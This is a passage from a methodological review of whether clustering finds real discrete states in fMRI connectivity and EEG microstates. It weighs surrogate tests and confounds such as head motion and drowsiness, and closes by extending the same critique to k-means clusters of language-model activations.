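3. Add that same angle to the phase of every region's wave at that frequency:

$$A_i(f)\,e^{i\theta_i(f)} \;\longrightarrow\; A_i(f)\,e^{i(\theta_i(f)+\varphi(f))}$$

4. Add the waves back together to get a new recording.

The amplitudes stay the same, so each region's signal fluctuates as slowly as before. All regions receive the same angle at each frequency, which preserves the offsets between them and therefore every correlation, including those between one region now and another a few seconds later. The alignment between waves of different frequencies disappears. An event at a particular moment, such as a sudden change of state, depends on many waves lining up at that moment. If an analyst draws separate angles for each region, the correlations disappear too, and real data will differ from the surrogates merely because the real regions are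 correlated.

Autoregressive surrogates come from a fitted rule for how each image follows from the last:

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ lists the activity of all regions in image t, the matrix A holds the influence of each region on the others one image later, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The analyst estimates A from the real scan, picks a starting image, multiplies by A, adds fresh noise with the same correlations as the errors of the fit, and repeats until the artificial scan is as long as the real one. The artificial scan approximately keeps the correlations within an image and between neighbouring images. Keeping correlations across longer gaps takes extra matrices for earlier images. Fitting all regions at once matters because fitting two at a time, which takes less computation, is prone to false positives.

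Laumann and colleagues (2017) instead started from random numbers and shaped them to match the frequencies and correlations of real scans. Surrogates from all three methods are stationary, meaning that the process behind them doesn't change over time, and linear, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus noise. Their values also follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The analyst makes hundreds of surrogates, computes the same score for each, and checks how often one scores as high as the real scan.

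The choice of score can decide the outcome. Laumann and colleagues used multivariate kurtosis, which measures how often the whole pattern of activity lies unusually far from its average:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[(x_t-\bar x)^\top S^{-1}(x_t-\bar x)\right]^2$$

S is the covariance of the regions over the whole scan, and T is the number of images. For two regions with a fixed relationship and normally distributed signals, β is 8. Switching raises it only slightly. If the regions spend half the scan correlated at 0.5 and half at −0.5, β is 9, and a milder switch between 0.3 and 0.5 gives 8.07. With no switching at all, β rises to about 38 if one image in a hundred comes from a distribution five times as wide, as might happen when the person moves.

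Miller and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that very high kurtosis more plausibly indicates noise or motion than an especially active brain, and that a low value is weak evidence about mental life. The arithmetic of kurtosis supports their argument and helps explain why Laumann and colleagues found a strong relationship between kurtosis and head motion. But the objection does not apply to the near-identical clusters, because those came from the standard pipeline and did not depend on kurtosis.

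### When real scans and surrogates match

For most participants in the Human Connectome Project, tests with phase-randomised and multivariate autoregressive surrogates cannot reject the hypothesis that the recording is stationary, linear and Gaussian. The resting brain could still have states, because a hidden Markov model with fixed switching probabilities is stationary even though it keeps changing state.

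A model that switches between states is not Gaussian, because a mixture of differently shaped clouds of data doesn't form a single bell-shaped cloud. Strong switching should therefore produce a mismatch with the surrogates if the scan is long enough. Finding no mismatch in a short scan is evidence against large, distinct states, but subtle ones could still exist. If there is a mismatch, it may come from switching, a nonlinear blood-flow response, or a few violent head movements.

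Abrol and colleagues, whose large replication study was described in the previous section, also ran conservative surrogates of this kind. Some of their summary measures differed significantly from the surrogates, and they concluded that the model behind the surrogates does not fully explain fMRI data. This is good evidence that resting scans contain more than a fixed set of correlations and chance, but it does not show that the difference comes from changes in brain state.

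Miller and colleagues object more fundamentally that the surrogates contain distinct episodes, which they are supposed to lack. They describe a signal in three parts, each with its own average, variance and rhythm. If its starting point is shifted at random, with the end wrapped round to the beginning, the collection of shifted signals is stationary, because no moment differs on average from any other. Yet every signal in the collection still has three obvious episodes. They also filter random noise to keep only frequencies near 0.08 Hz, about one cycle every 12 seconds, and the result swells and fades in long stretches that look like episodes. They argue that the waking brain is always moving between thoughts, moods and sensations, so a proper comparison would have to look unlike any real scan. Comparing scans with surrogates that closely resemble them will therefore hide these shifts.

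Their examples show that a stationary process can have episodes. But filtered noise gets louder and quieter because its component waves drift in and out of phase, while the rule that generates it stays the same. A louder stretch is a real feature of the recording, but it doesn't show that the underlying process has changed. If such noise gives the same clusters as a brain, the clusters cannot be evidence that the brain switches between regimes, even if it does. Both sides accept that people's thoughts change at rest, but they disagree about whether windowed correlations can detect those changes. Miller and colleagues come close to assuming that they can.

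### Head motion and its removal

When someone's head moves in the scanner, even by less than a millimetre, brain tissue shifts relative to the small cubes in which the machine measures signal. The movement also disturbs the magnetic field. The signal then jumps in many regions at once, which makes their activity look correlated.

Windowing magnifies the effect of head motion. If two unrelated signals both jump by five standard deviations in a single image, their correlation rises from zero to about 0.09 over an eight-minute scan of 240 images, but to about 0.52 in a window of 22 images. If the window moves one image at a time, 22 windows in a row contain the jump before the correlation falls back. K-means could easily assign those windows to a state of high connectivity, so a single nod would look like a state lasting 44 seconds.

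Analysts usually try to correct for head motion with regression first. Software estimates the head's position in every image as three shifts and three rotations. Analysts then fit each region's signal as a weighted sum of these six values and subtract the fit. Many also subtract the average signal of the whole brain, which is called global signal regression, because breathing and some movement affect every region at once.

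Because the weights come from the whole scan, windowing can bring the noise back. Suppose a movement signal m leaks into two regions with weight 2 in the first half of the scan and weight 0 in the second, and the person moves equally in both halves. The best single weight is 1. Subtracting m with that weight leaves +m in the first half and −m in the second, so the cleaned signals no longer correlate with movement over the whole scan, and the data pass the obvious check. But every window still contains m, and in the second half the correction added it. Because both regions carry m with the same sign at any moment, it raises their correlation throughout.

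Censoring is a cruder method that discards images in which the head moved more than a set distance since the previous one. According to Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, censoring combined with a reduction of the global signal works best against motion effects in whole-scan connectivity. Only 32% of the papers they surveyed used censoring, and 24% included motion as a covariate, a variable whose influence is meant to be subtracted in the final statistics. They consider removing motion effects from windowed connectivity an especially difficult problem that still needs work.

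Censoring also discards data. In *Excessive data censoring in fMRI undermines individual precision and weakens brain-behavior associations*, Mejia, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined this loss in people with unusually long scans. A strict threshold may not remove enough extra noise to make up for the data it discards. The loss matters most in short windows. Removing eight of a window's 22 images raises the standard error of the transformed correlation from 0.23 to 0.30, even if the remaining images are independent. Correlations will then vary more across a restless person's windows than across a still person's, so censoring can make a difference in movement look like a difference in how much connectivity varies.

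Many psychiatric patients move more in the scanner than healthy people do, and children move more than adults. In the 2024 survey, 81% of studies measured a clinical population, usually against healthy controls. A difference in dwell time between patients and controls, which earlier studies looked for in stroke and cocaine use, could therefore come from head motion.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes how a researcher named Kay checks such findings, after worrying that head motion alone explained a correlation between ADHD and brain connectivity. Kay splits each person's scan into the half with less movement and the half with more. Diagnosis is the same in both halves, so if its correlation with connectivity differs between them, motion probably explains part of it. The method works well for lasting traits but less well for temporary states, because a person who starts to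 move more may also have become bored, anxious or sleepy.

### Drowsiness

Falling asleep changes the brain's electrical rhythms and blood flow, and it recurs in everyone, so drowsiness meets any sensible definition of a brain state. A clustering that separates drowsy from alert windows has therefore found one. But few studies of resting connectivity set out to find sleep, and many interpret their states as something more like a train of thought.

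People often fall asleep in the scanner. According to a classifier that identifies sleep stages from fMRI, a third of supposedly awake people enter light sleep within three minutes of the start of a resting scan if their eyes are closed. In the survey by Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 46% of studies had participants close their eyes, and another 29% didn't report whether eyes were open or closed. Only 8% monitored wakefulness, and 8% considered it as a possible cause of their results.

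A study might find that people with depression spend more time in a weakly connected brain state, and link this to rumination, the habit of going over the same unhappy thoughts. But depression often disturbs sleep, so the patients may simply doze more during the scan. People with Parkinson's disease also tend to be sleepy during the day. In both cases, the brain state and the difference between the groups could be real, but the explanation could be wrong because the difference comes from sleepiness, which a doctor could detect without a scanner.

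The effects of drowsiness are difficult to remove from fMRI data because drowsiness alters breathing, heart rate and movement, which themselves affect the signal. Global signal regression seems to be the most effective way to remove differences between drowsy and alert connectivity. But the global signal also contains neural activity, so subtracting it can remove some of what researchers want to measure.

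Simultaneous electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, gives the connectivity states some independent support. Damaraju (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which windows from different connectivity states had distinct electrical signatures in awake people, both with their eyes open and with their eyes closed. Sampling error alone would not produce these differences, so the result is strong evidence against chance as the only explanation. It is weaker evidence against drowsiness, because people can become less alert without falling asleep, and changes in alertness affect both the EEG and connectivity. To separate alertness from the content of thought, a study would have to vary one while holding the other steady.

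### How much a known change of task alters connectivity

Scanning people during tasks allows a check that resting scans don't, because the researcher knows when the person's mental activity changed. Connectivity changes between tasks such as remembering, watching a film and learning a movement, consistently enough for a trained classifier to identify which task someone is doing. So correlations carry information about what a brain is doing, and the theory that they never change is false. But the classifier, like a probe, learned from labelled examples, and it could detect a difference too small to affect the k-means clusters.

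A person's brain connectivity does seem to change little between tasks or days. Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) analysed nine people from the Midnight Scan Club, who performed five tasks on each of ten days. Stable differences between people accounted for at least half of the variance in connectivity. Task effects common to everyone and day-to-day differences accounted for about 5% each, and task effects specific to each person accounted for about 10%. The researchers regard the networks as largely fixed features of the individual that tasks modestly adjust.

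Laumann, Snyder and Gratton infer that an uninstructed change of thought at rest is unlikely to alter connectivity more than a switch between tasks does. If the task effect is a few per cent of the variance and a one-minute correlation is mostly noise, detecting the effect of a passing thought would take a great deal of data. They add that thoughts change within fractions of a second, which is far shorter than any window. They are more hopeful about detecting states that last for minutes, such as alertness, mood or a broad mode of thinking.

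They also point out that much of the evidence linking resting scans to thought concerns *activity*, meaning which regions are busy, and that these findings don't necessarily apply to changing correlations. People who report more negative thoughts in interviews after a scan may have somewhat different connectivity, but that could reflect a lasting trait rather than their thoughts during the scan. Scanning the same people repeatedly in different moods would help to separate the two.

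### A linear model can still be dynamic

Researchers who use hidden Markov models reply that a scan that matches autoregressive surrogates may still have a good deal of dynamics in it, because "dynamic" has two meanings. It can mean that correlations change during the scan, or that the activity of one region now predicts the activity of another a few seconds later. An autoregressive model has no changing correlations, but it is dynamic in the second sense, since shuffling the order of the images would destroy the relationships it describes.

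The two kinds of dynamics are also hard to separate in practice. Consider a brain that obeyed both rules at once:

$$X_t \sim \mathcal{N}(A\,X_{t-1},\; \Sigma_k)$$

The matrix A describes how each image influences the next, and the noise switches between several correlation patterns $\Sigma_k$. An analyst who knew this could estimate both A and the switching. An ordinary hidden Markov model omits A and an ordinary autoregressive model omits the switching, so each gives a distorted but informative account. A significant test for switching would show only that switching exists if this model is assumed. No realistic model of fMRI is available, so on this view there is no absolute answer to whether connectivity varies over time. An analyst should choose the description that suits the question. Hidden Markov models have proved useful for finding finer divisions of sleep, and for comparing how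 fast different brain areas change while people watch a film and while they recall it.

The same researchers argue that an effect can matter even if it explains little variance. In genetics, the largest patterns of variation in a population usually reflect ancestry, and investigators adjust for them to find the much smaller differences related to disease. Similarly, variation within a scan might predict some behaviours better than the large, stable differences between people.

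Both arguments are sound, and the second usefully warns against taking the 5% figure as proof that the effect is unimportant. But small effects need better measurement than large ones, and short windows don't provide it. Defending the states as useful also gives up what Hennig would call the realist claim. If the choice between one fixed set of rules and twelve switching states depends on what an analyst finds convenient, the states are part of the analyst's description of the brain. Researchers can still use them to track sleep, which they can check against an EEG. But the clusters alone are weak grounds for claiming that the resting brain has a certain number of ways of working.

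## EEG microstates and the linear signals that reproduce them

EEG records scalp voltages hundreds of times a second, so it can track changes far too quick for the fMRI windows of the previous sections. Researchers who cluster these recordings find a handful of patterns called microstates, each lasting about a tenth of a second. The patterns replicate very well, but artificial signals that follow one fixed linear rule produce much the same microstates.

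### From voltages to a sequence of letters

At any instant, the voltages at all the electrodes form a map of the scalp with positive and negative areas. In the 1980s Dietrich Lehmann observed that this map tends to hold its shape for around 100 milliseconds and then switch quickly to another. He suggested in 1990 that these stable periods were the "atoms of thought", although *EEG Microstates in Altered States of Consciousness* notes that the idea did not yet have strong evidence.

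Analysts now find the shapes by clustering. Brunet, Murray and Michel (2011), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Multichannel EEG*, describe the usual steps. The first is to measure how strong the map is at each instant, using the global field power:

$$\text{GFP}(t)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_i(t)-\bar u(t)\right)^2}$$

Here $u_i$ is the voltage at electrode $i$ and $\bar u$ is the mean over all $N$ electrodes. A flat map gives a value near zero. The clustering uses only the maps at the peaks of this curve, because the signal-to-noise ratio is highest there.

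The clustering ignores polarity. Brain rhythms repeatedly swap the positive and negative ends of a map while the same neurons stay active, so a map and its mirror image in voltage count as the same. Ordinary k-means would average the two to zero. The modified version assigns each map to the template with the highest absolute correlation, then replaces each template with the first principal component of the maps assigned to it.

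Finally, the analyst labels every instant of the recording with the nearest template. Some analysts match only the peaks to templates and place each switch halfway between two peaks. Others label every instant separately and then merge very short segments into neighbouring ones. Haydock, Kadir and colleagues (2025) point out in *EEG microstate syntax analysis* that this merging can make the labels fit the recording less well.

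The recording has now become a sequence of letters such as A, C, D, A. Researchers summarise it with each map's average duration, its number of visits per second, its coverage (the fractional occupancy of the fMRI studies) and the transitions between maps. They also report how much of the signal the templates explain:

$$\text{GEV}=\frac{\sum_t \text{GFP}(t)^2\,c(t)^2}{\sum_t \text{GFP}(t)^2}$$

where c(t) is the correlation between the map at time t and its template. Four templates typically explain 70% or more, which looks impressive for a signal from dozens of electrodes.

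### The evidence that microstates replicate

Khanna, Pascual-Leone and Farzan (2014), in *Reliability of Resting-State Microstate Features in Electroencephalography*, recorded ten people in three sessions at least 48 hours apart. They used four maps, to stay consistent with earlier work, and measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha. For m sessions with results $Y_1$ to $Y_m$,

$$\alpha=\frac{m}{m-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j \text{var}(Y_j)}{\text{var}\left(\sum_j Y_j\right)}\right)$$

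Alpha is 1 if everyone's results stay the same from session to session, and near 0 if they vary independently. When one set of maps was used for everyone, most measures had an alpha above 0.7, and the average was 0.81. The main exception was the duration of map D, at 0.25.

These figures look a little better than they are, because alpha measures the reliability of the average of all three sessions. An alpha of 0.81 over three sessions corresponds to a reliability of about 0.59 for one session, which is what a doctor with a single recording would have.

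Kleinert, Koenig and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of the EEG Microstate Approach*, used a much larger sample of 583 people, whom they recorded before and after a set of mental tasks. They brought 542 back for a second day, on average two months later, and used a different EEG system. They compared modified k-means with a hierarchical algorithm, which starts with every map as its own cluster and repeatedly dissolves the least useful cluster. Four measurements and two algorithms gave eight sets of maps.

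They chose the K that gave the most consistent maps across those eight sets. To measure this, they averaged the sets and calculated how much of the variance in the average maps each set explained. Five maps scored 97.0%, against 93.2% for four, 89.4% for six and 91.6% for seven. The five also matched types known from the literature, whereas the other values of K produced inconsistent combinations. Choosing K this way was bound to produce some consistency, but the agreement across days and equipment is still striking.

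Durations, visits and coverage were also reliable. Kleinert and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Reliability was good to excellent over about two hours and moderate to good over two months, with no steady decline even after more than six months. Transitions were much less reliable, and when the researchers grouped people by the interval between the two days, 329 of 400 values for transitions fell below 0.5, which counts as poor. Popov and colleagues, who tested 188 adults about a week apart with different software, found mostly poor reliability even for the simpler measures.

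Most researchers have used four maps rather than five. Four became the convention after early studies, and later studies often adopted it without testing alternatives. *Academic burnout in higher education*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, fixes K at four in advance because that is the usual choice. Among studies of patients with impaired consciousness, *Source-resolved electroencephalogram microstates reveal opposing prefrontal-posterior dynamics and a candidate temporal-to-precuneus pathway* uses five maps and *Multiple patterns of EEG parameters and their role in the prediction* uses six.

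The reliability studies also provide weak evidence that the maps are not well separated. When Khanna and colleagues found new maps for each recording instead of using one common set, mean alpha fell from 0.81 to 0.52. Kleinert and colleagues also got clearly worse reliability with each person's own maps. Noisy templates from short recordings may explain some of the drop, but we would also expect a drop if many instants lay near the borders between clusters, because small changes in the templates would then move many of them across.

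### States from noise and from linear models

In *On the danger of detecting network states in white noise*, Hlinka and Hadrava (2015) re-created the analysis behind Betzel and colleagues' published claim that the resting brain jumps between states lasting about 100 milliseconds, but ran it on white noise instead of EEG. The method is related to microstate analysis, but it clusters patterns of synchronisation between electrodes instead of scalp maps. The white noise consisted of random numbers with no relation between electrodes or from one moment to the next. Hlinka and Hadrava made 100 artificial 20-channel recordings, each representing five seconds of EEG.

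The noise produced states lasting tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The slower the rhythms the filter kept, the longer the states lasted, as in the original study. The processing causes this because filters and windows make neighbouring moments alike, much as overlapping windows do in fMRI. White noise did not reproduce the original study's scalp patterns, but surrogates made from a real EEG segment gave patterns that looked broadly similar.

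Hlinka and Hadrava could not replicate the analysis exactly because the original paper described its clustering algorithm too briefly. They used plain k-means instead, mostly showed results for K = 3, and judged the patterns by eye. They conclude that the evidence for the states may be insufficient, but say explicitly that they are not claiming the states do not exist.

Jajcay and Hlinka (2023), in *Towards a dynamical understanding of microstate analysis of M/EEG data*, used a large set of EEG recordings to test whether linear signals reproduce microstates. Surrogates made by phase randomisation, as described in the previous section, had microstate properties largely similar to those of the real recordings. Jajcay and Hlinka then fitted an autoregressive model and generated artificial EEG from it, and the resulting microstates were highly comparable to those in real EEG.

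They also found that the three classic clustering algorithms give nearly the same results, and that the results of a hidden Markov model differ the most. Both algorithms that agreed in the reliability studies are classic ones, so their agreement is weak support.

It may seem odd that a signal without states could hold one map and then switch abruptly. A small example shows how it happens. Take two uncorrelated maps of equal strength, a and b, and let each rise and fall ten times a second, with b three times weaker and a quarter of a cycle behind:

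$$x(t)=3a\cos(20\pi t)+b\sin(20\pi t)$$

The strength of x peaks every 50 milliseconds, when the b term is zero and the map is exactly a or its negative. Between peaks, the strength dips and the map passes through b, changing shape nine times as fast as at the peak. An analyst who labels each instant with the nearer map gets 40 milliseconds of A, 10 of B, 40 of A, and so on, even though nothing in the equation switches.

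Brunet and colleagues report similar behaviour in real EEG, where maps stay stable while the field is strong and change when it is weak. The equation above also produces long stretches with one label, as would almost any signal that changes smoothly. But Brunet and colleagues, writing about averaged responses to a stimulus, take such stretches as direct confirmation of the microstate model, because their fitting does not force neighbouring moments to share a label.

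Typical durations may also be largely due to the alpha rhythm, which runs at roughly ten cycles a second and dominates EEG when people close their eyes. It would produce about 20 strength peaks a second. If five equally common maps were assigned to those peaks at random, an average visit would last 1.25 peaks, or 63 milliseconds, which matches the average that Kleinert and colleagues found. This calculation is rough, since real peaks are less regular and real maps are not equally common. The visits in Khanna and colleagues' data averaged 100 milliseconds, or about two alpha peaks, which is longer than random assignment would give. A linear signal can also produce these longer visits if its pattern drifts slowly from one peak to the next.

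The share of variance that the maps explain is no better as evidence of discreteness. Suppose a signal wanders evenly through every blend of two uncorrelated maps, favouring none of them. Four evenly spaced templates then leave no blend more than 22.5 degrees from its nearest template, and the explained variance is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sin 45^\circ}{4\cdot\pi/8}\approx 0.95$$

Real EEG varies in more than two dimensions, so four maps explain less of it. But the skull blurs the brain's electric field, so neighbouring electrodes record similar signals and the number of important dimensions stays small.

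This explains how microstates can be both reliable and continuous. People differ in their brain rhythms, so if those rhythms largely determine the microstate measures, the measures will also differ reliably between people. Phase randomisation preserves the power at each frequency, and Khanna and colleagues found that relative power in the alpha band and the faster beta band accounted for 92% of the variation in average microstate duration. That figure is probably inflated because the study had only ten people, and an earlier study had put it below 44%.

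Consistent maps don't require gaps in the data either. A round cloud of points can be cut in half equally well at any angle, so k-means with K = 2 will cut it differently from sample to sample. A long thin cloud has one best cut, across its length, and k-means will find it every time. Five maps may be consistent when four are not because the cloud has one clearly best division into five and several nearly equally good divisions into four. Replication alone therefore cannot establish that the states are discrete, however many people and sessions it covers.

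As with fMRI, if linear models reproduce the microstates, an analyst cannot use them to show that the brain has discrete states, though the brain may still have such states.

### A map made by the electrode cap

Many studies report an extra map in which a straight line from the nose to the back of the head separates positive from negative voltages. It appears with different caps and scanners, most often when researchers record EEG and fMRI together, and some have given it a physiological meaning. *Vertical Topography in EEG Microstates* (Jordánek, Lamoš and Mareček, 2025; preprint 2024) attributes it largely to cap movement.

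The study recorded 77 people at rest in a shielded cabin and in an MRI scanner, without removing the EEG cap in between. The vertical map appeared in 53% of people in the cabin and 92% in the scanner, where it covered 18% of the recording. People whose heads moved more had more of it.

Jordánek and colleagues then put the EEG cap on a ball filled with nickel sulphate solution. In the scanner, six maps explained 96.8% of the variance in the ball's "EEG", more than any set of microstates explains in people. The strongest map had the vertical line and alone accounted for 55%. In the cabin, the vertical map disappeared, and 99% of the recording matched no template well enough to be labelled.

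They also recorded the ball while engineers ran the scanner's magnet down to zero for an upgrade. The vertical map faded with the field, and it surged whenever a technician physically handled the machine. The likely mechanism is simple induction. The cap's wires form loops, and when a loop of area A changes shape in a steady magnetic field B, it generates a voltage:

$$V=-B\,\frac{dA}{dt}$$

The researchers estimate that vibrations that change the area by a few tenths of a square millimetre are enough to match the artifact. The wires run in two bundles, one on each side of the head. Without spatial smoothing, the map's dividing line zigzags along the places where neighbouring wires separate to the left or right.

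The artifact also distorts the other clusters. Each instant gets only one label, so time assigned to the vertical map is lost from the maps of brain activity, and the artifact may split a continuous period in one of those maps into two. With K fixed at four, the artifact can take up one template, leaving three to cover everything else. This is a particular problem for combined EEG-fMRI recordings, because researchers use them to link microstates to fMRI networks, and the links they have reported are inconsistent.

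Movement may not explain every vertical map. Vertical maps also appear in recordings from the cabin, where no scanner magnifies the effects of small movements, and Jordánek and colleagues acknowledge that some brain activity could produce similar maps.

### Sequences, anaesthesia and the continuous view

Much of the case for microstates now rests on the order in which the maps appear. In a Markov sequence, the next map depends only on the present one. The review by Haydock and colleagues reports that von Wegner and colleagues found information about earlier maps persisting in real sequences for up to about a second, which a Markov sequence could not reproduce. *Noisy network attractor models for transitions between EEG microstates* (2019) finds that models with a single setting for long memory do not fully fit the sequences either.

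This is good evidence against the simplest models of switching, but a linear signal can also produce labels with long memory. In the two-map example, A always lasts 40 milliseconds and B always lasts 10, so an observer who knows the time since the last switch can predict exactly when the next one will come. In a Markov sequence, knowing that time doesn't help predict the next switch. For evidence about discreteness, researchers would need to test whether real sequences differ from those of a linear model fitted to the same person.

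Microstates also change with what people are doing and how conscious they are. *Transient Topographical Dynamics of the Electroencephalogram Predict Brain Connectivity and Behavioural Responsiveness* relates them to whether drowsy people respond. Artoni and colleagues, whose work Haydock and colleagues review, found that repetitive runs of six maps, such as ABABAB, were more common in deeply anaesthetised people, while varied runs, such as ABDCBA, were more common in alert people. Sikka and colleagues trained a neural network on microstate sequences, and it correctly distinguished rest from stress 63–73% of the time, although average durations, coverage and transition probabilities did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

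These results make it hard to dismiss microstates as noise. They are weaker evidence of discrete states, because anaesthesia and stress can change the brain's rhythms, which would change the labels. Searching through sequences also makes false discoveries more likely. Four maps can form 108 sequences of four and 78,732 sequences of ten, while a three-minute recording contains only about 1,800 visits to a map.

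Haydock and colleagues favour a continuous view. They criticise winner-takes-all labelling, which assigns each instant to a single map and discards how closely it matched the others. They cite Mishra, Englitz and Cohen (2020), *EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon*, among the critics of this labelling. They propose treating the recording as a path through a space of possible maps, with the microstates as landmarks that the path approaches and leaves.

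On that view, a sequence of microstate letters can still be a useful summary, just as compass points are useful even though directions vary continuously. Hennig calls this constructive clustering, and it needs a different kind of evidence. A hospital could use microstates to monitor anaesthesia even if they aren't atoms of thought, but it should check whether they predict a patient's condition better than the strength of the alpha rhythm, which is easier to measure and doesn't require choosing K.

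## Word identity, position and text length as the counterpart of head motion

Analysts can read a language model's activations exactly, without the scanner noise, head motion or blurring by the skull that affect brain recordings. But k-means mostly groups activations by whatever varies most among them, and without controls that is usually the current word, the subject of the text or the token's position in it.

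### What uncontrolled clusters contain

A plain k-means run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, shows roughly what to expect. The input was a million activations from layer 20 of 28, taken from a broad mix of documents and excluding each document's first token. With K = 64, the clusters included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical text and drug codes. Further splits gave the word "in" several clusters of its own, one for "in" after a verb, one for "in" in medical text and one for "in" at the start of a sentence.

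These clusters look good on two tests. In one, a language model acting as judge saw 20 snippets from one cluster and 20 from different clusters, and picked out the real cluster about 97% of the time. This test is undemanding, because 20 snippets that all highlight a preposition are easy to recognise. It also used only the 20 snippets nearest each cluster's centre, so it doesn't cover the borders between clusters.

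The other test was an intervention. One cluster held the word "org" in Java import statements. Moving an activation to that cluster's centre made the model continue the code as if "org" had just appeared. The model uses what the cluster represents, but here that is the identity of a word, so a cluster can pass an intervention test without being a regime.

Results are similar for models that reason at length. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) clustered activations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, while it solved mathematics problems. The clusters switched at seemingly arbitrary tokens and largely reflected individual words. This finding calls for some caution because the clusters were a baseline for the researchers' own method, but the Qwen clusters show a similar pattern.

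Averaging over a sentence weakens the influence of single words, but the resulting clusters may still not match reasoning steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averaged the same model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, ran k-means with K = 12, and compared the clusters with labels for each sentence's function, such as solving or reading. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.131. HDBSCAN, which clusters only the points in dense regions, left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned.

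*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) offers stronger evidence of separate groups. The researchers gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and clustered the activations at the last token of each prompt. Their method estimates the density around each point, treats each density peak as a candidate cluster, and merges two peaks if the dip between them is no deeper than chance would produce. The number of clusters, K, is therefore not fixed in advance.

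They compared the clusters with known labels using the adjusted Rand index:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-R_{\text{chance}}}{1-R_{\text{chance}}}$$

R is the share of question pairs that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. A perfect match scores 1 and a chance match scores about 0.

| Model | Match with subject: early layers, five worked examples in the prompt | Match with answer letter: late layers, after fine-tuning |
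|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | about 0.20 |

In 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, more than 80% of the members came from one subject. Without worked examples in the prompt, the match between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. The pool of examples had only five per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, as is usual for this test, all the prompts on one subject contained the same five examples in some order. The clusters may therefore reflect shared text as well as shared subject matter.

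Fine-tuning (further training on a task) mainly affected the second half of the network, where the questions formed four or five large clusters according to whether the answer was A, B, C or D. A remembered "B" and a guessed "B" could easily fall in the same cluster. Doimo and colleagues note that uncertain answers tend to lie near the borders between the letter clusters, so guessing would show up as closeness to a border rather than as a separate cluster.

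### Word identity and frequency

Word identity has such a strong influence because the residual stream starts as a vector for the current word, and later blocks only add to it. The effects also appear in older models. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reports isolated clusters in the activations of models such as BERT, and *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) describes clusters of punctuation and common function words. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) reports that local structure reflecting word type and frequency changes greatly under fine-tuning, so such clusters may not persist when the same model is updated.

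Frequency matters partly because training adjusts a word's starting vector mainly when the word occurs. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for some rare characters had stayed close to their initial values. A model also has to guess more often about obscure people, whose names are rare, so a cluster of rare names could be mistaken for a cluster of guesses.

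Using deeper layers helps somewhat. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) found surface cues in the early layers and syntactic patterns in the middle layers. But activations at layer 20 of Qwen still grouped strongly by word.

### Position in the text

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured the effect of position by splitting each activation into four parts:

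$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t}$$

The first part, μ, is the average of all activations. The position part, $\text{pos}_t$, is the average activation at position t minus μ, and the context part, $\text{ctx}_c$, is the average activation in text c minus μ. The rest is what remains of an activation after subtracting these three parts.

After subtracting μ, the size of the position part relative to the whole activation was 0.84 in GPT-2 on web text, but 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. So position is a much smaller problem in Llama 2, but still a problem. The context part clustered by document and topic. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between context parts was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters.

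The components that encode position form a smooth curve, often a spiral, with no gaps. K-means would cut it into consecutive stretches, and every text would seem to pass through the same states in the same order. An analyst could easily name these states "setting up", "working" and "concluding", although only the token count had changed.

### First tokens and dominant dimensions

A few numbers inside some activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values up to 2,622 in Llama 2 7B, where the median size was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. (The usual name, massive activations, refers to these single numbers, not to whole activations.)

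Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how they arise. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention blocks treat it in the same way in every prompt and push it towards a particular direction s. A feed-forward block in an early layer then amplifies that direction:

$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

Here h is the block's input and λ is a large constant for the affected dimension k. Because of the square, doubling the input along s quadruples the output. The large values then persist in the residual stream until a late block cancels them. In the seven models the researchers tested, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered these values at the first position. Full stops and line breaks can trigger them at other positions because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger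 further, to a single dimension of the block's input.

The effect on k-means is drastic. Take texts of 500 tokens, so that the first token makes up a share p = 1/500. In Llama 2 7B its two large values average about 2,557 and −1,507, which puts it at a squared distance D² of about 8.81 million from ordinary tokens. If each dimension otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical figure in Sun, Chen and colleagues' data, then separating first tokens from all the others explains this share of the variance:

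$$\frac{p(1-p)D^2}{p(1-p)D^2+4096\times0.5^2}\approx0.94$$

That is far more than the 64% from splitting a bell curve, and here the gap between the clusters is real. The split would replicate on new texts and have a high silhouette score, but it would only identify where each text begins.

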